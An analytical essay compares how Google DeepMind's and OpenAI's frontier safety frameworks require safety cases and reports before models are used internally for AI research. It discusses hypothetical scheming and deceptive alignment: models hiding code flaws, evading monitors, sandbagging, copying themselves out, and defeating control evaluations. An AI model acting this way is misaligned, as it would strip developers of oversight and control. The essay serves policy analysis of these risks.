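# Safety documentation before internal use of AI models in Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety frameworks

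## Safety cases, internal use and the two frameworks

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the companies' policies for handling AI models capable enough to cause severe harm. Each company tests its models for a short list of dangerous capabilities and promises certain precautions once a model has them. AI research is on both lists because a model that can speed up or take over the work of building better models could do damage while the company uses it for its own research, before any customer has access.

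Google DeepMind and OpenAI both have written rules for using AI models internally, and both rely on documents that some staff write and others review. Google DeepMind uses a safety case, a type of document that originated in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI uses two internal reports, a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections around it are sufficient.

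### What a safety case is

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: the objectives (what must be true for the system to count as safe enough), the arguments that those objectives hold, the evidence for the arguments, and the scope (the conditions under which the argument is valid). The developer must convince a reviewer who starts by assuming the system is unsafe. Usually the developer writes the case before a major decision, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to whoever makes the decision.

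Safety cases were in use nearly sixty years before the AI industry became interested in them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their first formal use in the UK to the nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that their products were safe by following design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to assess the safety of the whole system. Safety cases were the alternative, and they later spread to aviation, defence, healthcare and self-driving cars.

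Suppose a company wants to run a new model as a coding agent (a model that edits and runs code by itself) on its own research software. In miniature, the safety case might go like this:

- Claim: using the model this way carries an acceptably low risk of severe harm.
- Argument: the model cannot sabotage the software unnoticed, because an automatic monitor checks every change and an engineer approves any change that touches training or security.
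- Evidence: in trials where testers told the model to hide flaws in its code, the monitor and the engineers caught almost all of them.

A set of test results is only the third line. It doesn't show whether a model with aims of its own would hide flaws the same way as a model following a tester's instructions, whether the model did its best in the trials, or whether "almost all" is good enough when the software will train the next model. In a safety case, the developer has to answer such questions in writing, where a reviewer can spot a weak answer.

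Feakins and colleagues would probably still find this example thin. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. They object that developers have so far mostly written AI safety cases at the end, when the model exists and they only have to decide whether to deploy it. The argument then rests on the developer having found nothing wrong. Such a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

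Safety cases have a long history in other industries, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, even though most practitioners think they do. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

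Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" more narrowly than safety engineers do. The glossary of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines a safety case as "an assessable argument" that the severe risks from a model's critical capabilities have come down to an acceptable level. It supplements a residual risk assessment, an estimate of the risk that remains after the company applies its safeguards. The safety case therefore concerns one model, while the framework covers every frontier model the company builds. Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case must explain why following the developer's framework keeps the risk acceptable, as well as show that the developer followed it.

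### Internal deployment

Internal deployment means making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report on how companies should govern such use, gives this definition, and Google DeepMind's glossary has nearly the same one. Internal deployment differs from training, in which the company is still making the model, and from release, in which outsiders get access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) makes the same distinctions, with separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

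A model can stay in internal use for a long time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues expect that companies will never release some advanced models, for two commercial reasons. First, AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, so a model that can replace them may be worth more to the company if it is used internally than if it is sold. Second, keeping its best model private prevents competitors from using it.

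The risk comes largely from what the model can access. A customer's chatbot normally works with what the customer gives it, while a model that does AI research inside the company may need to read the company's code, including its secret algorithms, and run experiments on large computing clusters. It may write much of the code that trains its successor. If the company allows it, the model may also add that code to the shared code base without an engineer reviewing it first. Human review was the best practice when Stix and colleagues wrote, but they doubted that reviewers could keep up once models produced code fast enough. The effects can also compound, since a model that speeds up research brings forward the next model, which may speed it up further.

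Protections may also be weaker for models used inside a company. Companies restrict some capabilities before a release and train the public version to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with harmful requests too. Companies have less incentive to add protections to a model that only their staff use, because their reputation and customer satisfaction depend less on it.

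Stix and colleagues concentrate on two threats. The first is loss of control through a scheming model, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A company might unknowingly use such a model for AI research, and the model could then gather access and resources while appearing to do its job. The second threat is a concentration of power. If one company automates its AI research and capabilities rise very quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), that company could gain enormous power unnoticed and unchecked, enough to disrupt democratic institutions.

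A safety case about a model's behaviour can address the first threat, but it is much less useful against the second, where the model may be doing exactly what the company wants.

Much of this was informed guesswork in April 2025, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged, because there was no public evidence of what permissions companies gave their internal models. OpenAI has since supplied some evidence that the general worry is sound. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, during which staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on these failures, and then restored limited access. This can be seen as a benefit of internal use, since the failures surfaced before any wider release. But they surfaced because the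 model was already at work, and a document written beforehand should prepare for that situation.

A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had been concentrating its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on large runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It considered these its highest-risk workloads because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

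Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework uses the term "high-risk internal deployments" for internal uses that could enable severe threats. It gives two examples: automating machine learning research and development (ML R&D) and building internal security infrastructure. Using the same model to tidy up meeting notes would presumably not count.

### The two frameworks

Both companies' frameworks are frontier AI safety policies, a concept introduced in 2023 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Companies began to publish such policies voluntarily that September, and twelve had done so by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In most of these policies, the company defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, and tests its models against it. When a model reaches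 the threshold, the company applies safeguards, and someone with authority decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

Google DeepMind's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Version 3.1 of its framework added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI has two thresholds, High for capabilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm and Critical for capabilities that open new routes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind does not define severe harm numerically.

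The decision process is also similar at both companies. At Google DeepMind, "the appropriate governance function" makes the decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, reviews the two reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

These policies are no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, although each developer still describes its own thresholds and approach. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, including for internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

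OpenAI published its framework first. It introduced the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) as a "living document" and issued version 2 sixteen months later. Google DeepMind has revised its framework more often.

| Company | Version | Published | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First CCLs, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | An approach to deceptive alignment, alongside misuse |
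| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A CCL for harmful manipulation; safety case reviews for some large-scale internal deployments |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | TCLs; a single risk domain for ML R&D and misalignment; a glossary |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 | First processes for tracking and protecting against catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 | AI self-improvement as a category of its own; Capabilities and Safeguards Reports |

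In the table, misalignment means that a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. Deceptive alignment means that such a model behaves well under observation to hide its misalignment. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the detection and monitoring of deceptive alignment among that version's subjects.

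Google DeepMind's most important change for internal use came with version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that the company would extend its safety case reviews beyond external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced ML R&D capabilities, because these deployments "can also pose risk".

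Both frameworks may change again soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not seem to have released version 3 by early December 2026, so version 2 is still current. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's announcement page listed 3.1 as the newest version of its framework.

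### Security controls and safeguards on behaviour

Both companies distinguish two kinds of protection but name them differently. Security controls, which Google DeepMind calls "security mitigations", stop people from stealing a model's weights or tampering with them. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Typical controls are hardened interfaces to the systems that store the weights and strict limits on which employees can access the weights. Google DeepMind grades its controls on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Higher levels on the scale are meant to stop more capable attackers.

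Safeguards, which Google DeepMind calls "deployment mitigations", deal with what the model does when someone runs it. They include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its actions and written reasoning, and limiting what it can access. OpenAI further divides them by whether they guard against malicious users or a misaligned model that causes harm on its own.

Either kind of protection can fail while the other works. A thief who copies the weights of a well-behaved model may be able to remove its safety training and use it for anything. A misaligned model can plant a flaw in code the company has asked it to edit, even if nobody can steal its weights.

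Security controls and safeguards against misaligned models overlap in places. Google DeepMind notes that security controls also guard against a model copying itself out of the company. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments and restricted access to tools and networks as stricter security controls, alongside encryption and protection of the weights. But version 2 of the Preparedness Framework also includes restricted permissions as a safeguard against a misaligned model. A sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, can serve as both a security control and a safeguard against misalignment.

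The distinction matters more for internal use than for a release. Controls against theft are meant to keep out people who should not have access to the model. When a company uses a model to work on its own code and training runs, the model's access is legitimate. The company then relies mostly on safeguards on the model's behaviour, together with any limits on its permissions, to protect its research if the model is misaligned.

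## The capability levels that trigger the rules

Each company's capability thresholds determine how early it has to apply its rules for AI research. Google DeepMind has two CCLs for ML R&D and a lower TCL for models that could evade oversight. OpenAI has a High and a Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, its term for an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

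### Google DeepMind's levels for AI research

The lower CCL is ML R&D acceleration level 1. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind says a model reaches this level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. The higher CCL is ML R&D automation level 1, which a model reaches when it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

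Both definitions have changed considerably since 2024.

| Version | Lower level | Higher level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, 1.0 | Could significantly accelerate research at a leading lab if widely deployed, e.g. by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could automate the whole AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labour costs |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | "Can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, e.g. to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Can automate the whole pipeline at a competitive cost, compared with humans who use AI tools |
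| Google DeepMind, 3.0 and 3.1 | "Has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially from historical rates | Can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

The lower level has not included a number since version 3.0. Version 1.0 gave a figure for algorithmic progress (getting the same performance from less computing power) and version 2.0 gave one for AI progress as a whole, so it is hard to tell which was stricter. The current level also doesn't say which years "historical rates" covers. That could matter if progress speeds up gradually, because each fast year becomes part of the history with which Google compares the next one.

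The lower level also now covers only what a model has already done. Version 1.0 covered what a model could do, and version 2.0 covered both what it could do and what it had done. Google DeepMind dropped "can or" in version 3.0, which does not explain the change. An acceleration that has already happened is easier to establish than a predicted one, but a model can't reach the level until someone has used it for AI research.

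The higher level has probably become easier to reach, at least on cost. Its new scope is harder to interpret, because "any team" could mean every such team or at least one. "Every team" is the more natural reading, and it also fits Google DeepMind's reasoning about security. Google DeepMind recommends very strong security at this level because someone with unrestricted access and enough computing power could quickly reach much more powerful capabilities. A model that could replace only one small team would hardly make that possible.

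Acceleration level 1 is unusual because it describes an effect on the pace of research, whereas Google DeepMind describes CCLs in general as the minimal capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm. That effect also depends on how many people use the model, what they use it for and which tools they use with it. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". The same model could therefore reach the level at one company and not at another.

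The reasons for these levels have changed too. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind treated ML R&D as a misuse risk, in which malicious actors get hold of a model and use it to build powerful AI. By version 3.0, it was also concerned that a model capable of ML R&D might be better at undermining human control, and that the model's usefulness might encourage wider and riskier deployment. Both can happen inside the company without anyone stealing the model.

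### Stealth and situational awareness

The third level in Google DeepMind's ML R&D and misalignment domain is the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of its setting, such as whether someone is testing it. Stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches this TCL when its instrumental reasoning (roughly, its ability to work out steps towards a goal) gives it enough of both that, without additional mitigations, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

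This definition is fairly cautious because a model reaches the level if Google DeepMind can't rule out that the model could undermine control, even without evidence that it would. The level depends on the model's capabilities, so a well-behaved model can reach it. Google DeepMind considers the model's inclinations later, when it assesses the remaining risk.

The definition is almost the same as that of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, a CCL in version 2.0. Google DeepMind kept that level in version 3.0 but labelled it "illustrative only" and gave no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 has such criteria, but the level is now a TCL, so it stands for significant rather than severe harm.

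Versions 2.0 and 3.0 also had an Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, for models that might undermine human control despite monitoring of their written reasoning. According to the copy of version 2.0 in AGORA, a model reached this level once automated monitoring could no longer pass a control evaluation, which tests whether the monitoring would catch a model that was trying to cause harm. Version 3.1 has no equivalent, so a model that learns to evade this monitoring stays at the same TCL unless its research abilities reach a CCL.

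A review of the new version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered adding TCLs an improvement but found that the framework still relies on internal judgment and has limited external accountability.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI split up a broad category called Model Autonomy. It made one part, self-improvement, a Tracked Category, which means that it has thresholds and OpenAI tests for it regularly. It moved two other parts, the ability to act alone over long periods and the ability to survive and replicate, to a list of Research Categories, which have no thresholds. OpenAI chose to track self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and could cause severe harm in ways that are hard to predict.

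OpenAI counts a model as High when it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. The baseline is how the researchers worked in 2024. Fixing the baseline year keeps the bar from rising as everyone gets used to better tools, but it also makes the comparison harder each year, since fewer people at the company work as they did in 2024.

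OpenAI treats High as an early milestone, a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that it will need at the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise critical commentary, had little objection to this threshold, calling High "not too high" and models below it not scary in this category.

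A model reaches Critical when it is "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. Either of two indicators is enough:

- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a generation in just four weeks.

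OpenAI has no Tracked Category for stealth. Two of its Research Categories cover similar behavior: Undermining Safeguards, which includes deceiving or colluding to defeat oversight, and Sandbagging, which means performing differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal requirements, does set levels for stealth. At tier 3 of its loss-of-control risks, a model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, and monitoring its reasoning cannot reliably show whether it is evading control. This resembles the level that Google DeepMind dropped. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, and they do not include the fivefold test.

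| Level | What the company measures | Baseline | Evidence | Who is compared with whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration level 1 | Pace of AI progress | "Historical rates", undated | Tests, expert assessments, Google's own research pace | AI progress with the model, against past progress |
| Google DeepMind: automation level 1 | Ability to do a team's work | Current cost of the team | The same | The model, against a Google research team |
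| Google DeepMind: Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Ability to evade basic oversight | None | Tests, with experts as needed | The model, against the oversight around it |
| OpenAI: High | Impact on researchers' work | 2024 | Tests and overall judgment | Researchers with the model, against the same researchers in 2024 with a human assistant |
| OpenAI: Critical, leading indicator | Research ability | Human scientists, no date | Tests and overall judgment; no specific test named | An AI agent, against human research scientists |
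| OpenAI: Critical, lagging indicator | Time per model generation | 2024 | The pace of progress over several months | AI progress now, against AI progress in 2024 |

### How much progress comes before Critical

A lot of progress can happen before a model meets OpenAI's lagging indicator. If four weeks is one fifth of the time a generation took in 2024, a generation took about 20 weeks then. At five times the speed, each week brings as much progress as five weeks did in 2024. OpenAI does not define "several months". If it means 13 weeks, a model would meet the indicator after 65 weeks' worth of progress at the 2024 rate, or just over three generations. If it means 26 weeks, that rises to 130 weeks' worth, or six and a half generations. That is two years' more progress than the 2024 rate would have produced in those 26 weeks.

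This leaves out the progress made while research is speeding up. Research is unlikely to reach five times the 2024 rate overnight. If it sped up steadily to that level over 26 weeks, it would average three times the 2024 rate and add another 78 weeks of progress.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection. It takes "several months" as six and assumes that research goes straight to five times its old speed and stays there. The post puts the total at roughly three years of progress, though the exact figure is two and a half. It says the assumption is generous to OpenAI, because research that had reached five times its old speed would probably continue to ten or twenty times. The post also notes that Anthropic, a rival developer, used a twofold acceleration as its threshold. Google DeepMind did the same,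 as an example, in version 2.0 of its framework. Six months at double speed is one year of progress.

OpenAI's label "lagging indicator" suggests that it would have to wait until the pace had lasted several months. More charitably, "sustainably for several months" might mean that OpenAI judges the pace could continue for that long, in which case it would not have to wait.

The best reply OpenAI could make to this arithmetic is that either indicator alone is enough. If the company recognised a superhuman research-scientist agent as soon as it had one, the model would count as Critical before any of this progress accumulated. The LessWrong post dismisses this leading indicator on the grounds that a warning comes too late once a model already does research better than the best humans, and that OpenAI gives no benchmark or method for recognising such a model. The second objection seems stronger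 to me, since even a late warning from the leading indicator would come earlier than one given months into a fivefold acceleration.

The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, could also fail to come first, because thousands of agents that are each a little worse than a top scientist might together speed research up fivefold. OpenAI has another way to act early, since version 2 requires additional safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical as well as for those that have reached it. Version 2 does not describe how OpenAI would make such a forecast.

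The LessWrong post also argues that nobody can measure the lagging indicator. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or say how to tell whether two steps between models are equivalent. Even the best-measured trend, the efficiency of pre-training algorithms, is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months in an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely. The post concludes that a fivefold acceleration over several months might be within the measurement error. That may be an overstatement, since the interval spans a factor of about three, but comparing two such uncertain rates over a few months would increase the error.

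The post proposes instead to halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months, as determined by an independent body. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper for a leading machine learning conference. The post describes the number as somewhat arbitrary. The advantage of this threshold is that evaluators could test a model before the company relied on it for research, although they would need tasks that take people months.

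### The same problem at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's acceleration level 1 has a similar timing problem. A safety case is due before high-risk internal deployment, and the company lists automating ML R&D as an example of one. But a model reaches the level only after it "has been used" to accelerate AI development.

Suppose Google DeepMind gives its researchers a new model in January, and by July AI progress has doubled in speed. The model reaches acceleration level 1 in July at the earliest. If the company writes the safety case then, its researchers have already been using the model for six months.

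The other levels reduce this problem. Automation level 1 still depends on what a model can do, so Google DeepMind can test whether a model has reached it. A model may also reach the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL before it accelerates research much. Reaching that TCL leads to a risk assessment that covers high-risk internal use, but not to a safety case.

### Alert thresholds and indicative thresholds

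Google DeepMind addresses the timing problem mainly with alert thresholds, each set somewhat below a CCL. It runs early warning evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, to see how close a model is to the CCL. Reaching the alert threshold should indicate that the model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind then examines how close the model is and draws up a response plan, so that it can prepare mitigations in time.

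Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework specified the size of this safety buffer. Google DeepMind wanted to be confident that a model would trigger the warning before three months of fine-tuning or a sixfold increase in effective compute could bring it to the CCL. Effective compute combines model size, data, algorithms and computing power in one measure, and a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. Later versions don't include such figures. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. It may also move an alert threshold that a model has already reached if it judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risks are acceptable.

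For ML R&D, Google DeepMind also allows the pace of its own research to count as evidence of a model's capability. With most dangerous capabilities, outsiders may work much harder to get harmful results from a model than the company does in its tests, so the tests have to be conservative. But Google DeepMind does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than it does. If a model does not speed up its own researchers much, the model probably won't speed up others much either.

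This reasoning is sensible, and observing real research is a better way to tell whether a model speeds it up than running a benchmark. But the company has to separate the model's contribution from the effects of more staff and computing power, and outsiders cannot easily check the result. A model could also look weaker than it is if the company's own researchers are slow to adopt it.

Evidence from research pace also comes too late to give a warning before internal use. An alert at a 30% acceleration comes earlier than one at 100%, but in both cases the model is already in use. Only tests can give a warning before that. Version 3.1 requires a full assessment before a new model's first external deployment, but staff may start using the model well before then.

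OpenAI's counterpart is the indicative threshold, a score set in advance on an automated test. A model that reaches this score may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI can then order a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or outside evaluators, and it makes the final decision based on all the evidence. A low score can be enough for the Safety Advisory Group to conclude that the model is below High.

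Indicative thresholds therefore have no built-in buffer like the one Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are supposed to provide. OpenAI itself regards a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and prompts may bring out more. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the lack of a buffer, arguing that a company needs one to get from this lower bound to an upper bound.

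OpenAI has since described a more cautious practice in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It says it applies safety margins and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It could do the same for the capability of a superhuman research scientist, but it would first need a test that could rule out that capability, and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not name such a test.

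## Google's rule for internal use, version by version

Google DeepMind now requires internal approval before its staff use certain models for high-risk work such as automating AI research. In 2024, it listed monitoring of internal use as an option. In early 2025, it required a safety case only before public release. It extended safety cases to some internal uses in September 2025, then changed which internal uses require them in April 2026.

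### Version 1.0: monitoring as an option

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind sorted its safeguards on model behaviour into four Deployment Levels, from 0 to 3. Level 0 was ordinary safety training and filtering, and Level 1 added safeguards against the specific dangerous capability. At Level 2, the company would use a safety case to set a target for how robust the safeguards had to be. It would deploy the model only after a red team (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had helped show that the safeguards met the target.

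The top two levels included measures for internal use. Level 2 included some protection against employees inappropriately accessing the capability, "such as automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments". Level 3, which was meant to prevent all use of the capability, added "restricted and monitored internal use". Google DeepMind described the techniques for Level 3 as an open research problem.

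Google called these options illustrative and had not yet decided which CCL would require which level, so it had not committed to a fixed rule even for a model that could automate AI research. The monitoring was meant to catch employees who misused a capability. Misaligned AI appeared only in a list of possible additions to later versions.

### Version 2.0: safety cases before public release

In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the Deployment Levels with a single procedure for all misuse CCLs, based on the old Level 2. Staff would develop safeguards and a safety case. "General availability deployment" would take place "only after the appropriate corporate governance body determines the safety case" for each CCL to be adequate. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that the company made the change because it believed all critical capabilities warranted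 such a thorough process.

This rule was firmer for releases but didn't cover internal use. Google DeepMind defined general availability as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. That definition excluded use by staff, and probably limited previews too. The company also dropped the line about monitoring large-scale internal deployments. ML R&D was still a misuse domain, so a model that could automate AI research needed a safety case before general availability, but Google's own researchers could use it without one.

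A new section on deceptive alignment came closer to the problem. In it, Google DeepMind wrote that AI developers "should" make a safety case that a model is safe to deploy "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". It described two claims that such a safety case could rest on:

- The model isn't capable enough to undermine human control substantially.
- Automated monitoring would catch the model's malicious behaviour, and a control evaluation has confirmed this.

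Because it used "should," this was advice to the whole industry, whereas the misuse procedure stated what Google DeepMind would do. The section also did not distinguish internal from external deployment.

Google DeepMind's researchers wrote a safety case of the first kind in 2025, arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, and the company cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as research. That safety case was published and covered a released model, so outsiders would presumably learn even less about one for a model used only inside the company.

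### Version 3.0: large-scale internal deployments

Version 3.0, from September 2025, was the first to require a safety case for internal use. For models that reached an ML R&D CCL, it allowed "external deployments and large scale internal deployments" only after the governance function had found the safety case for each CCL adequate.

Flynn and colleagues explained that misuse was no longer the only concern at these levels, because a model might take actions that nobody had directed and the company would probably use such models in its own AI development and deployment. The suggested safeguards therefore changed from safety training, misuse filters and response protocols in version 2.0 to limits on what the model can do, monitoring, auditing and alignment training in version 3.0.

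Google DeepMind did not define "large scale". The term could refer to the number of employees who use a model, the number of copies running at once or the computing power they consume. An agent that five researchers run on ten thousand chips would be large in scale by computing power but not by number of users.

Version 3.0 still had a separate, illustrative section on misalignment, but Google DeepMind seemed less sure of its main safeguard, automated monitoring of a model's reasoning. In version 2.0, it believed this was an effective mitigation at the lower instrumental reasoning level. In version 3.0, it described monitoring as "one possible mitigation", which it "may" apply in high-stakes internal deployments. The framework therefore placed no firm duty on Google DeepMind when a model was good at evading oversight, unless the model also reached an ML R&D CCL.

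### Version 3.1: high-risk internal deployments

In April 2026, Google DeepMind rewrote the rule. "External deployments and high-risk internal deployments" can now go ahead only after the governance function determines that the residual risk is acceptable. If the model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), this determination includes a safety case.

In version 3.0, the safety case was the risk assessment, and reviewers decided whether it was adequate. In version 3.1, the safety case supplements the risk assessment, and reviewers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The new wording gives reviewers more room to accept a mediocre safety case for other reasons, though it may make little difference in practice, since it would be odd to accept a risk after rejecting the argument that it is low.

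The bigger change is from "large scale" to "high-risk". The glossary counts an internal use as high-risk if it has "the potential to enable severe threat scenarios", as automating ML R&D or building security infrastructure would. The two terms cover different uses, as these hypothetical cases show for a model that has reached an ML R&D CCL:

| Internal use | Version 3.0, "large scale" | Version 3.1, "high-risk" |
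| --- | --- | --- |
| All employees use the model for email and documents | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Ten researchers let the model design and run training experiments on its own | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A small team uses the model to build the system that controls access to model weights | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Thousands of engineers use the model as a coding assistant, sometimes on training code | Covered | Unclear |

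"High-risk" fits the danger better than a test based on size, because an agent that runs experiments for ten researchers could do much more damage to the next model than one that drafts emails for a whole company. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind could have automated some of its research in a small pilot without a safety case. Under version 3.1, such a pilot needs approval before it starts.

The disadvantage is that "high-risk" is harder to check than the size of a deployment. An auditor could count users, copies or chips even without an official cut-off. But staff have to judge whether a use could enable a severe threat, and they have to do so before the assessment that would tell them how dangerous the use is. Uses also change. The company might introduce an assistant for ordinary coding, and a few months later engineers might be using it on training code. Version 3.1 does not specify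 who would notice this and reclassify the deployment.

The coding assistant in the last row is an unclear case because Google DeepMind does not say how much automation counts as "automating ML R&D". According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), some components of AI research are already becoming automated, though people remain involved. A lot of everyday coding with AI could be high-risk if partial automation counts, but very little would be if only research without people counts.

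Google DeepMind could have avoided most of these losses by keeping both terms and requiring approval for any deployment that was either large-scale or high-risk. Scale now matters only as a factor in the risk assessment, where Google DeepMind notes that small and private deployments may pose much less risk.

The company did not draw attention to the switch, which appears in neither the version 3.1 change log nor the short note on the new version that Google DeepMind added to Flynn and colleagues' announcement. The wording was still current in late September, when Rijo (2026) reported in the trade press article *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that 3.1 was the newest version on Google DeepMind's list.

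Version 3.1 also merged misalignment with ML R&D. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, suggests that the company did so because the two risks involve similar threats and need similar safeguards. The merger gave misalignment a proper procedure for the first time. A model that reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL now needs a risk assessment even if it isn't useful for AI research.

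### The procedure in version 3.1

For a model that has reached the TCL or an ML R&D CCL, Google DeepMind sets out the following procedure:

1. Staff develop safeguards, such as limits on what the model can do, monitoring, auditing and alignment training.
2. They test how well the safeguards would work in both internal and external deployment, and write a residual risk assessment. They may go back and forth between this step and the previous one.
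3. If the model has reached a CCL, they add a safety case.
4. The governance function reviews the assessment, along with any safety case. External and high-risk internal deployments can begin only if it finds the residual risk acceptable.
5. After deployment, staff may update the safeguards, the assessment and the safety case in response to monitoring and incidents. Material updates to a safety case go back to the governance function.

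The residual risk assessment can cover the chance that someone, or the model itself, will get around the safeguards or switch them off. It can also cover the size of the deployment, the model's tendencies, any earlier incidents, and how the model's capabilities might improve after the assessment. Later improvements are particularly relevant to AI research, because staff may give a model better tools within weeks of its approval.

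In step 4, the safeguards must have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm from the proposed deployment" to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind does not give a number for that level and says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". A reviewer could therefore accept more risk from a very useful internal deployment than from a less useful one, although the company doesn't say how much more.

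Step 5 fits internal use less well. Google DeepMind bases its updates on "post-market monitoring", which means watching a product after it goes on sale, but a model that only employees use is not on sale. The natural equivalent would be to review logs of what the model does for staff. The company lists monitoring among its safeguards but does not say that it must use these logs in the safety case. Updates are also optional, since the documents "may be updated" after an incident.

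### What the TCL and the CCLs require

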